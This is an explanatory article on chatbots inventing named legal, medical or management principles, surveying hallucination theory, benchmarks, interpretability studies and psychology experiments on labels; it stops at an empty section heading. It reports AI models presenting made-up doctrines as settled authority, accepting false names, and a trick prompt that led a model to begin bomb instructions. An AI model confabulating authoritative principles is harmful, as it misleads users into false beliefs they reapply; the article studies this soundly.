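# Invented Named Principles in AI Advice

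## What an invented principle is

An invented principle is a named rule, doctrine, test, condition, maxim or framework that a chatbot's answer presents as established, although it exists only in that answer or the question that prompted it. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes support their advice with invented principles from law, medicine, religion or management. They also explain invented principles that users mention.

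"Reversion nullius" is one of 725 made-up legal terms in *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test of how models respond to things that do not exist. It sounds right because Jung and Gonen assembled the terms from pieces of real ones. In property law, a reversion is the return of land to the person who granted it, or to that person's heirs. *Terra nullius* and *res nullius* are also real principles. *Indigenous rights, peoples, and space exploration* (2021) translates them as "nobody's land" and "nobody's thing" and describes their use in arguments that outer space is empty and open to claim.

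Suppose a user's grandfather gave a field to a village club that has since dissolved. The user, who is the grandfather's only heir, asks who owns the field now. Both answers below are illustrations, not test outputs.

> *(Illustration, with the name)* Under the settled doctrine of reversion nullius, land given to a body that no longer exists returns to the giver's heirs. The field is yours, and you may fence it.

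> *Illustration, without the name:* The club no longer exists, so the field has come back to you as your grandfather's heir. You may fence it.

The advice is the same in both versions, and it may well be wrong, since the outcome depends on the deed and on local law. A reader can see that the plain version is a bare assertion and ask what supports it, but the name in the other version makes the advice seem already supported.

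### Models, training and hallucination

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is and writes by choosing one small piece at a time. It learns these probabilities in training, when engineers run it on enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, lists Wikipedia, Reddit, news articles, books, blogs and scientific papers among the usual sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the general distribution of language from a large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce false statements, but neither stage gives it a list of existing doctrines.

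Hallucination is the usual word for this kind of error, but its definitions vary. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean plausible falsehoods. The British judiciary's guidance of October 2025, quoted in the barristers' magazine Counsel, uses a broader definition, "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate", which covers almost any mistake. Jung and Gonen define hallucination as fluent content without factual support, which fits invented principles best. Their definition also makes scoring simple, because if a tester knows that a term does not exist, any information a model gives about it counts as a hallucination.

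Retrieval means looking up documents, for example by searching the web, and giving them to the model before it answers. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots with made-up terms, probably because the search finds nothing. But *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, found that retrieval appeared to improve answers to legal questions but did not eliminate hallucination.

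The best response to a question about "reversion nullius" is an abstention, in which the model says that it does not know the term, or that the term seems not to exist, instead of explaining it. Jung and Gonen define abstention broadly, also counting a request for more context, a suggestion that the user meant a similar real term, and a tentative guess from the parts of the name. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that several abstaining answers still made false claims about related subjects.

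### Five cases

In unprompted coinage, the model itself introduces the name. *"Actorive"??*, a guest post by Rips on the linguistics blog Language Log in May 2026, gives a small real example. During a discussion of grammar, a model began to use the adjective "actorive" repeatedly, in phrases such as "direct actorive eventuality recovery", as though linguists used the word. Rips found it neither in the Oxford English Dictionary nor through Google. "Actorive" is a technical term, not a principle, but invented principles appear in the same way, as unfamiliar expressions in expert prose with nothing to mark them as new.

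A model accepts a false name when a user's question contains an invented name and the model answers as if it were real. Jung and Gonen asked models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an event they had made up. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and coined another false name by saying that the crash was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Similarly, Google's AI suggested to Rips that "actorive" was "an archaic or reconstructed variant" found in early phonetic research or badly transcribed Latin.

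Sometimes an answer misstates a real principle. It might say, for example, that *terra nullius* allows anyone to move into a house that has stood empty for a year, when the principle concerns something else. This error is harder to catch than an outright invention because a reader who only checks that the name exists will find it and be reassured. An earlier version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, contains a test for this kind of error made up of ten questions that ask a tool to define a well-known doctrine from standard law courses, such as "What is the near miss doctrine?"

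Conversely, a real rule or idea sometimes gets an invented name. "Actorive" is an example of this as well as a coinage, because the idea behind it is sound. When Rips asked whether the word was real, the model answered "No — not really" and offered "agentive", which linguists do use. Advice of this kind can be correct, but a reader who tries to look up the rule finds nothing under that name and either discards good advice or passes on a bad label.

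Finally, a model can repeat a false name that somebody planted on the web. If a prankster published a page that explained "reversion nullius" as a doctrine of English land law, a model might be trained on the page or retrieve it, and then repeat its claims. Even a list that says its concepts are invented carries some risk. Jung and Gonen warn that a fixed set of made-up concepts might eventually appear in training data, which is partly why they offer a method for generating new ones.

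Whether a model that repeats a planted doctrine has hallucinated depends on the definition. *Innovation* uses a mathematical framework in which a fact is whatever belongs to the body of text from which the training data come, so the model has not hallucinated. By the everyday standard of Kalai and colleagues it has, because it produced a plausible falsehood. Under either definition, the person with the field has been given a false principle.

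Coined names and accepted names fit the definition of an invented principle exactly. An invented name for a real rule also fits, although only the name is invented. The other cases fit more loosely. When a real name is given false content, the rule as described does not exist. A planted name does exist outside the answer, but only on a web page, and no court, clinic or religious tradition uses it. Some answers fit none of these cases. For example, a model asked about the made-up "deathinducing excitation" may explain the real death-inducing signaling complex without mentioning the switch. Jung and Gonen leave such substitutions out of their framework but consider them undesirable because the user is likely to overlook them.

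The difference between accepting a false name and inventing one matters most when reading test results. A tester who gives a model false names learns how often it accepts them, but very little about how often it would invent one unprompted.

### False citations and wrong facts

The best-known failure of AI in law is the fabricated source, a court case or paper that does not exist. A real case has a docket number or a citation, and a recent journal article usually has a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, so a reader can look them up. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee gives this rule for lawyers using AI: "the authority must exist and it must say what you claim it says."

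Those are separate requirements, and courts see both broken. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions lists fabricated and misrepresented case law under separate headings. Its entry for *Riverchase v. Paula Goldwyn*, a January 2026 Kansas appeal in which a party had no lawyer, records three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in late May 2026 to require verification that the legal authorities identified in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

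This kind of check can miss an invented principle. If the answer about the field had cited a case for reversion nullius, a search for the case would have exposed the invention, but the answer cited none. Many genuine principles also appear in advice without a citation. No register lists every doctrine, maxim and rule of thumb, and a real one may have several names or survive mainly in teaching and practice. So failing to find a principle is a reason to suspect it was invented, but not proof. Jung and Gonen use the lack of an exact match in a very large collection of documents as a proxy for non-existence, and they concede that a few of their terms may exist.

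A plain factual error also differs from an invented principle in that its damage is mostly limited to one fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, three different universities, and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. None gave the right title or year. The dissertation exists, and anyone who believes one of these answers is wrong about little beyond that dissertation.

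A principle is general, so people apply it to cases that the model never discussed. The user with the field now believes that gifts to defunct bodies return to the giver's heirs. Next year the same person may apply this to a chapel or a charity's bank account, or explain it to a cousin, and draw a false conclusion each time without consulting a model again. Existing classifications do not capture this well. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates incorrect facts from fabricated entities, and errors that contradict the user's own text from errors that conflict with training data or reality. Reversion nullius would count as a fabricated entity in conflict with reality. A fictitious village would be classified the same way, although nobody could use it to decide an inheritance.

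### Coined labels in everyday prose

Most names that AI models coin unprompted are probably less grand than a Latin doctrine. *Invented Concept Labels*, an entry in tropes.fyi's online catalogue of AI writing habits, describes the ordinary form, which joins a word from the subject at hand to an abstract noun for a problem, such as paradox, trap, creep, divide or vacuum. Its examples include "the supervision paradox", "the acceleration trap" and "the identity inversion". According to the entry, such labels sound like established, rigorously defined terms and let a writer "name a thing, skip the argument".

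Suppose a manager asks an AI why a team keeps missing deadlines, and the AI replies that the team has fallen into the acceleration trap and should stop hiring for a quarter. The reply looks like a diagnosis even though the AI hasn't explained what the trap is, how to recognise it, or why a hiring freeze would help.

*AI Writing Tropes to Avoid* is a collection by one observer, ossama.is, who says that AI helped to write it. It marks invented labels as "rising" but gives no counts, and the entry does not show where its examples came from or that nobody had used them before. The catalogue is useful as a description of a pattern, not as a measurement. A neighbouring entry, on the appeal to familiarity, covers the habit of calling something "a classic" or "famously" true without evidence. Together, the two habits produce something very close to an invented principle, a new label presented as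 if it were already well known.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, is better evidence that models do this. According to the guide, Anthropic's model can produce text that is hard to follow after long working sessions, and developers can counter this with an instruction to avoid "labels you made up earlier" in the final summary. Anthropic presumably wrote the instruction because it had seen the problem, but the guide gives no frequency and concerns private shorthand more than false authority.

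An odd-sounding term can also be real. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for the clipped English of AI coding agents, found that many of the strange words already existed in technical fields he did not know well. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* gives "gated on" and "load-bearing" as examples. A reader who doesn't recognize a name has reason to check it, but not proof that it was invented.

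### Harmless coinage

People often coin terms, and a model that never did would write less well. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison shared a new term, "meat proxy", for a person who blindly pastes AI output to colleagues. His post defines the term and credits it to Niklas Gruhn, and an update notes a similar use by Frank Allenby in March. Readers can therefore tell that it is a new term and not an established principle. *Indigenous rights, peoples, and space exploration* similarly uses the new names "Lunar Nullius or Martian Nullius" alongside *terra nullius*, the real principle whose history its argument depends on.

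Coining a name is harmless when the writer says it is their own shorthand and doesn't use it to support the advice. Deleting the name and rereading the advice tests the second condition. The reasons for reading AI output before sending it on remain without the term "meat proxy", but the answer about the field loses its only authority without "the settled doctrine of reversion nullius". If that answer had read "call this reversion nullius, my own shorthand for land that goes back when its owner ceases to exist", the user might still have received bad law, but would have known to ask where the law came from.

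A model may define a shorthand term properly early in a long session, then use it without explanation in the summary, which is perhaps the only part that anyone else reads. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out its working vocabulary unless it introduces the words again. But a colleague who copies one paragraph of the summary into a policy document has no such instruction and may leave the definition out.

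## How language models produce names for things that do not exist

### Names made of reusable parts

A language model can write a name it has never read, because each piece of text it adds only has to follow plausibly from the text before it. This happens easily with names in expert fields, because most of them follow a few patterns. Lawyers put a surname or a description in front of "doctrine", "rule" or "test", or pair a Latin noun with a modifier. Doctors put a surname in front of "syndrome" or "sign". A model that has read thousands of such names gives a fairly high probability to new ones with the same pattern. For example, if a passage about abandoned land mentioned *terra nullius* in the previous sentence, "nullius" is a plausible next word after "reversion", although lawyers do not use the phrase "reversion nullius".

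Language models readily make up named concepts on request. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models invent concepts in college subjects and write about them as if they were real. Llama 3 8B came up with "the Fractal Permeability of QuarkNodes" for physics, Claude 3 Sonnet with "the theory of Narrative Resonance" for literature, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a "Quantum Resonance Voting" system for politics. The parts are mostly ordinary words, and only the combinations are new. For the published version (2025), the team searched for the generated concepts on Google and found nothing relevant for over 90% of them, so few can have been copied directly from training text.

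*KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, asked a model to coin one word for a concept from its description alone. Of the results, 45% were blends, which join parts of existing words. Only 7.2% were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the words that people had coined.

In both studies someone asked the model to invent something, and a model that invents well on request does not necessarily invent things unasked. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) scored 79 models for imagination and hallucination on the same answers and found that as one score rose, the other mostly fell. Recombination therefore explains how a model can produce a well-formed doctrine, but not how often it will include an invented one in advice.

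### A place in the sentence for an authority

Expert advice contains phrases that usually precede a name, such as "under the doctrine of", "courts apply the" or "this is a classic case of". Once a model has written one of these phrases, almost every grammatical continuation is a name, and an admission of ignorance would read oddly.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a model filling in a fact it lacks. Given the words "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her may continue with "Portland" because a city name fits there. Portland is a real place, but there is no fixed list of things that can follow "the doctrine of", so a model completing that phrase may invent a name.

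Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides some evidence of this pressure. It traces the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as a trick prompt leads the model to begin instructions for making a bomb. Signals that favor grammar and consistency pushed the model to finish its sentence, and it refused only when it started a new one. The same pressure could lead a model that has written "under the settled doctrine of" to add a name, though nobody seems to have traced that case.

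A model may also select a name before it writes the words that introduce it. Researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it selected the rhyme word "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote the line to end on that word. If models plan the names of doctrines in the same way, the name is already active in the model when it writes "under the settled doctrine of", and rewording that phrase would do little to prevent the name from appearing.

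### Why training produces false statements

Parts and sentence patterns explain the form of an invented name, but not why a model doesn't keep to real ones. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation that starts with pretraining. They argue that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so a model that can't tell them apart well must also write falsehoods.

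To make this precise, they imagine a sorting test that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are true statements drawn from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible false statements picked at random. Any language model can take the test without further training. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as an error. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. The model's two error rates then obey this inequality:

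> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model sorts wrongly.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so the fraction is small.
- **δ** (delta) measures poor calibration. Take all statements with probabilities above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model generates one of them and how often they occur in the training text.

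Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If a model produced that group of statements too often or too rarely, simply rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

Suppose every statement has the form "the name of the rule about X is Y". There are 100 true statements, all equally common in the training text, and 9,900 false ones, so the threshold is a probability of 1/9,900. The model assigns a higher probability than that to 72 true statements and 198 false ones, so it misjudges 28% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones. True and false statements each make up half the test, so err_iiv is 15%. The fraction |V|/|E| is about 1%. If δ is 2%, the inequality implies that at least 30% − 1% − 2% = 27% of what the model generates is false.

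In the same example, the statements above the threshold make up 72% of the training text, so with δ at 2% they make up at most 74% of the model's output. The remaining 26% or more must come from below the threshold. The 28 true statements below it have such small probabilities that together they account for less than 1% of the output, so at least 25% of the output is false. The 198 false statements above the threshold add at least another 2%.

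### Facts that appear only once

A model will sort badly when there is no pattern to learn. Birthdays are the standard example, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model just after pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

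The "about" matters for small collections because the full theorem subtracts δ, a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is nearly 12 percentage points, so even if δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of less than 8%. With a hundred million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 18%.

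This account only partly fits the names of principles. The surname attached to a rule is close to arbitrary because it can't be inferred from the rule itself, and an obscure maxim that appears in one old treatise is much like a birthday that appears in one obituary. But many names describe the content of the principle. A language model can often guess those names correctly from the pattern, and its wrong guesses sound right because they follow the same pattern.

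### What the theorem leaves out

The inequality applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable in general. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would imitate its training text poorly. Post-training can also reduce the calibration that the inequality depends on, as it did with GPT-4.

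The theorem also counts an answer with an invented doctrine the same as one with a wrong date, and it does not predict which the model will write. The bound is an average over questions like those in the training text. A question about "reversion nullius" would be rare in that text, and Kalai and colleagues list unusual questions as a separate cause of error.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still hallucinate after post-training because of the tests developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing on such a test can raise a model's score but never lower it, so the paper proposes scoring rules that reward abstention.

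This part of the argument explains why models accept invented names better than it explains why they coin them. When a user asks what reversion nullius means, the model has to explain it or abstain, and exam-style scoring favors an explanation. When a user asks who owns a field, the model could give the same advice without naming a doctrine. Leaving out the name is not abstaining, and it would not lower the score on a test that grades only the conclusion. Coined names must therefore have another cause, perhaps the habits of expert prose.

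### Signals for known and unknown names

A model might avoid many of these errors if it had an internal signal that marked unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such signals in two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and reproduces the result in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers began with basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata, and asked each model for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal numbers into a large set of separate signals, few of which are active at once. They compared how often each signal was active at the last piece of known and unknown names. They ranked each signal by its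 worst result across the four types, to find general signals rather than ones specific to, say, unfamiliar songs.

The best signals were in the middle layers of the network. One was active on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered names resemble invented principles because each is a plausible combination of familiar parts, yet the model still classified them as unknown. This is evidence that familiar parts do not always lead a model to treat a name as known. But the researchers did not test doctrines, syndromes or maxims, and a one-word change to a famous title may be easier to detect than a new pairing of two Latin terms.

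Next they changed the signals to see whether the model's answers would change. Across 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" signal made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" signal, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

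Part of the mechanism seems to involve attention, the process by which a model carries information from earlier words to the point where it is writing. Certain components normally retrieve facts about a name, and the "unknown" signal made them attend to the name less. The researchers found the signals in the base model, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training had apparently put an existing mechanism to a new use.

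Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and signals for known names switch that default off. For "Michael Batkin", an unknown person, the default stays on and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signals artificially, the model replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen by accident if a model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. A half-familiar term such as "reversion nullius" might cause the same error, which would help explain why models accept false names, but this is a guess.

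### Recognition is different from truth

Cheang and colleagues later disputed how much such signals reveal. They argue that the signals show whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. For example, Barack Obama's name is closely linked with Chicago. A model can use that link to state correctly that Obama studied there, or incorrectly that he was born there, and its internal activity looks much the same both times.

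Cheang and colleagues asked each of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 factual questions. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. A large shift meant that the error depended on associations with the name, as in the Chicago case. A small shift meant that the model was guessing from little information, as with Brenda Johnston.

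In Llama, existing detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 at catching the guesses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.48 to 0.69 at catching errors that came from real associations. After being trained to refuse, the model did so on 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the association errors. Association errors were also more common for famous subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of answers about the least popular.

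These results show limits to what recognition can achieve, but they do not contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who were looking for recognition. A completely unfamiliar doctrine in a user's question should resemble the Brenda Johnston case, so an internal detector has a fair chance of catching it. A false account of *terra nullius* is closer to the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because the model has many associations with the real principle and draws on the wrong ones.

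Timing is also a problem when a model coins a name unprompted. Ferrando and colleagues read their signals at the end of a name already in the prompt. If the model is writing the name, a signal at that point would come after the name had been written, though a detector could still mark it for the reader. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) does this for long answers, but the names and other details in its test set are mostly dates, people and organizations, so its results are little evidence of how well the method works on doctrines.

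### Why different models invent alike

Zhou and colleagues used the made-up concepts described above to test whether one model could work out what another model's coined name was supposed to mean, which it could not do if the name were random. They used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, and 17 subjects including law and religion. Each model wrote multiple-choice questions about imaginary concepts and marked one of four options as correct. The models wrote half of the 8,840 questions directly. For the other half, they first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and then based a question on it. All the models then answered all the questions, in fresh sessions and without seeing the paragraphs.

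No answer can be right, since the concepts do not exist, and a model that guessed at random would match the marked option 25% of the time. The models matched it on 54% of the direct questions and 86% of the questions based on a hidden paragraph, where some pairs of models reached 96%. On direct questions, they matched it more often when the question came from their own model family. Some models often declined to answer direct questions, but refusals were rare on the paragraph-based ones. Claude 3 Opus, the most cautious, answered 44% of the direct questions and 87% of those based on a paragraph.

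Some of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. For most question writers, the marked option was the longest in over half of the paragraph-based questions. Three AI researchers who tried a sample of 340 questions scored 35% on the direct ones and 55% on the paragraph-based ones, also well above chance. But the models did far better than the researchers, and also beat simple strategies such as choosing the option with the most predictable wording. Zhou and colleagues also removed the options and let GPT models answer freely. Another model scored each answer, giving full marks for a match with the marked option and half marks for a match with any other. Average scores were well above zero, and higher for the paragraph-based questions, so the free answers still overlapped with the original options, though not always with the marked one.

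The agreement probably comes from pretraining. Older models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored near chance, while the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their chat versions. Zhou and colleagues suspect the training texts, which overlap heavily between developers and have grown enormously. Since so few of the concepts can be found on Google, the models cannot just be reproducing the same pages. They have learned similar patterns and extend them in similar ways. If the model that writes a question and the model that answers it were both trained on many theories with names like "Narrative Resonance", they will produce similar ideas about what that name means.

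The agreement also grew as the models wrote more. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models matched its later answers more often than its earlier ones, and longer questions produced more agreement than short ones. This may be relevant to long advice, where an invented doctrine can appear among paragraphs of consistent, familiar-sounding text. However, the newest model in the study dates from June 2024, and the experiment measured whether models agreed about the content of an invented concept, not whether they would coin the same name for the same problem.

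In some tasks, different models invent different answers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined how models match medical terms to the codes of SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. The models all tended to invent codes for the same terms, but the codes differed from model to model. The three chatbots asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation also gave three different answers. Invented codes may vary more because a code's digits follow almost no pattern, whereas the words in a doctrine's name suggest what the doctrine should be.

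### Does training on human approval favor named frameworks?

Developers often refine language models using human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer advice that comes with a named framework, this process could teach the language model to supply one whether or not it exists.

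The closest evidence concerns jargon. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference was slight, and much weaker than the one for answers with a list-like structure, which people had chosen 65.5% of the time.

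Reward models can strengthen a language model's tendency to use technical language. In one study, researchers rewrote answers to 100 questions to create pairs that differed mainly in how much jargon they used. In one case, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Four reward models trained on the same dataset rated the jargon version higher more often than people did. On average, their ratings disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the pairs. Training a language model on those ratings could make it sound more technical than its users want.

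Jargon is an imperfect stand-in for an invented principle. Lipolysis is a real process, and a dense technical sentence may put readers off where a short label such as "the acceleration trap" would not. Approval training can't be the whole cause, since base models produce falsehoods and fill in imaginary concepts without it. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories.

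No known study has directly tested whether raters or reward models prefer advice with a named framework, let alone an invented one. The method of Bharadwaj and colleagues would suit this question. Researchers could write the answer about the field twice, once with "the settled doctrine of reversion nullius" and once without, and compare the version people choose with the version the reward model scores higher.

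## Why a name makes advice more convincing

### Molière's "dormitive virtue"

In Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), a doctor asks a student why opium makes people sleep. The student replies that opium has a "dormitive virtue", and a chorus praises the answer. The joke is that a dormitive virtue is only a power to cause sleep, so the student has repeated the question in grander words. The answer about the field has the same flaw, since "reversion nullius" only renames the claim that the land returns to the giver's heirs.

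Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) point out in *The explanatory effect of a label* that the student's answer may be less empty than it looks. The medieval scholars Molière was mocking believed such terms referred to real powers inside a thing. On that reading, the student is claiming that something in the opium itself causes sleep, which is true, since opium contains morphine. A label can therefore be a clue that a cause exists, even if it doesn't identify the cause. Giffin and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether, and why, people prefer explanations with labels.

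### The Depathapy experiments

Each experiment had 160 American participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read one short story about odd behavior. In one, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half the readers learned that Randy tended to imitate people and obey commands. The other half learned that he had "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The researchers made up the name and used it in four stories with different symptoms, loosely based on real but little-known syndromes. Readers then rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 to 7.

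The wording after the name changed from one experiment to the next, and the unnamed version always matched it:

| Experiment | Wording of the explanation | Average with "Depathapy" | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a tendency to..." | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| 2 | "a condition that is defined by a tendency to..." | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| 3 | "a condition that causes a tendency to..." | 4.08 | 3.74 |

In Experiment 1, a meaningless word raised satisfaction by a full point. Experiment 2 tested whether this was only because the word made the tendency sound like a proper medical condition. Both versions called it a condition, and the name still added 0.81 points. In Experiment 3, both versions stated that the condition caused the behavior, and the name no longer made a statistically significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name normally leads people to infer a hidden cause, so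 it adds little once the text has mentioned one. Readers' other answers support this. In the first two experiments, those who saw the name agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the name's effect.

However, the printed average of 3.74 is probably a mistake. The paper also reports that the unnamed explanation did significantly better in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 2, by 0.41 standard deviations. Given the spread of the ratings, that is about three quarters of a point, which would put the average near 4.3. The name would then have had no advantage in Experiment 3, and the case for a hidden cause would be stronger than it appears from the table. If 3.74 is right, the name's advantage only fell from 0.81 to 0.34, and chance could easily explain a drop of that size in groups of 80 people.

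Another possible explanation is borrowed authority, meaning that readers assume experts stand behind anything with a name. Giffin and colleagues asked about this directly. In Experiment 1, agreement that experts recognize the disorder averaged 4.59 with the name and 4.24 without it, a nonsignificant difference. The name also did not significantly raise the belief that a medical professional had diagnosed Randy. These results are only mild evidence against a simple borrowed-authority account, because the 0.35-point gap for expert recognition was not much smaller than the 0.48-point gap for a common cause, which was significant.

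In Experiment 1, readers also blamed the person less when the tendency had a name (4.55 versus 5.40), and they were more confident that other people with the tendency would behave the same way. The effect on blame was not significant in the later experiments.

### What people remember a week later

Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people, mostly students. The name again made the explanation more satisfying and reduced blame, and this time it also made readers less inclined to find the person guilty. But it did not increase belief in a common cause, which fits poorly with the hidden-cause account. Aslanov and colleagues suggest that the name leads people to classify the behavior as an illness and then apply what they know about illnesses, including that illnesses have causes.

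In a second experiment, 133 students read a story and came back a week later to write down what they remembered. Only 5 of the 68 who had seen the word "depathapy" recalled it, yet 72% of that group described the behavior as an illness, compared with 25% of those who had read the unnamed version. They also remembered 37% of the story's facts, compared with 27% in the other group. They still blamed the person less and expected others with the condition to act the same way. The difference in satisfaction was no longer significant on its own, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

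If legal labels work like this, the user with the field may soon forget "reversion nullius" and remember only the claim that the law returns land to the giver's heirs. That belief would be harder to correct, because the user would have no name to look up.

### Established labels and new ones

Depathapy was new to readers, but nothing in the stories revealed that somebody had just made it up. "It turns out that Randy has Depathapy" reads like an ordinary diagnosis. In 2018 the psychologists Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman showed that people judge an explanation partly by label entrenchment, which is how widely they believe a community uses its label. This held even when the label carried no information.

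Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, tested the same idea with medical diagnoses. In one of their stories, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, the colleagues have learned that mental health experts accept this name. In the other, they have found no record of the condition and named it themselves. In both versions, nothing else is known about perreptophobia, so the reply is equally uninformative. Participants still thought it answered the question better when the name was already in use.

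The researchers tried to remove every good reason for this preference. In a second experiment, they told some participants that a patient's symptoms occurred together only by chance. The established label still made people more likely to believe the symptoms had a common cause. In a third, they stated that the label did not help describe, explain, treat or predict anything. Participants still rated the established label as a better explanation, not only as a more useful word in conversation.

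Mental health professionals were more skeptical and generally considered uninformative labels poor explanations, but they too preferred the established ones. The evidence for this preference is weaker than for the public (p = 0.039, against p < 0.001). The preference also disappeared among professionals, but not laypeople, when the order of the questions drew attention to what the researchers were varying. The number of professionals is unclear. The conference poster that presents the study gives 201, but its stated total of 1,054 participants leaves room for only 132.

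Political labels have a similar effect. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, ran four experiments with supporters of the two main American parties. Participants found a circular explanation more informative if either party's community used its label than if no community did. They found it even more persuasive when the community was their own. An invented maxim may therefore be more convincing with a phrase like "as our tradition teaches" than with a vague appeal to experts, although Molnar and Sloman did not test religious or invented sayings.

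An invented principle can still convince readers, although these results seem to predict that it will do badly because no community uses it. Participants marked down new labels because the story revealed that they were new, and a chatbot's answer seldom includes that information. A chatbot that cites "the settled doctrine of reversion nullius" is claiming that courts already use the name, so a reader who believes it will treat the label as well entrenched when it has no entrenchment at all. A name openly presented as shorthand, as in harmless coinage, should lose most of this benefit.

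Entrenchment also partly supports the borrowed-authority account. Giffin and colleagues found little sign that a bare name makes people think of experts, but a name became more convincing when Hemmatian and colleagues stated that experts used it. The two accounts may describe parts of one process, because the established labels also increased belief in a common cause. People may reason that a community would not have adopted a name unless it referred to something real.

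### Irrelevant science and made-up jargon

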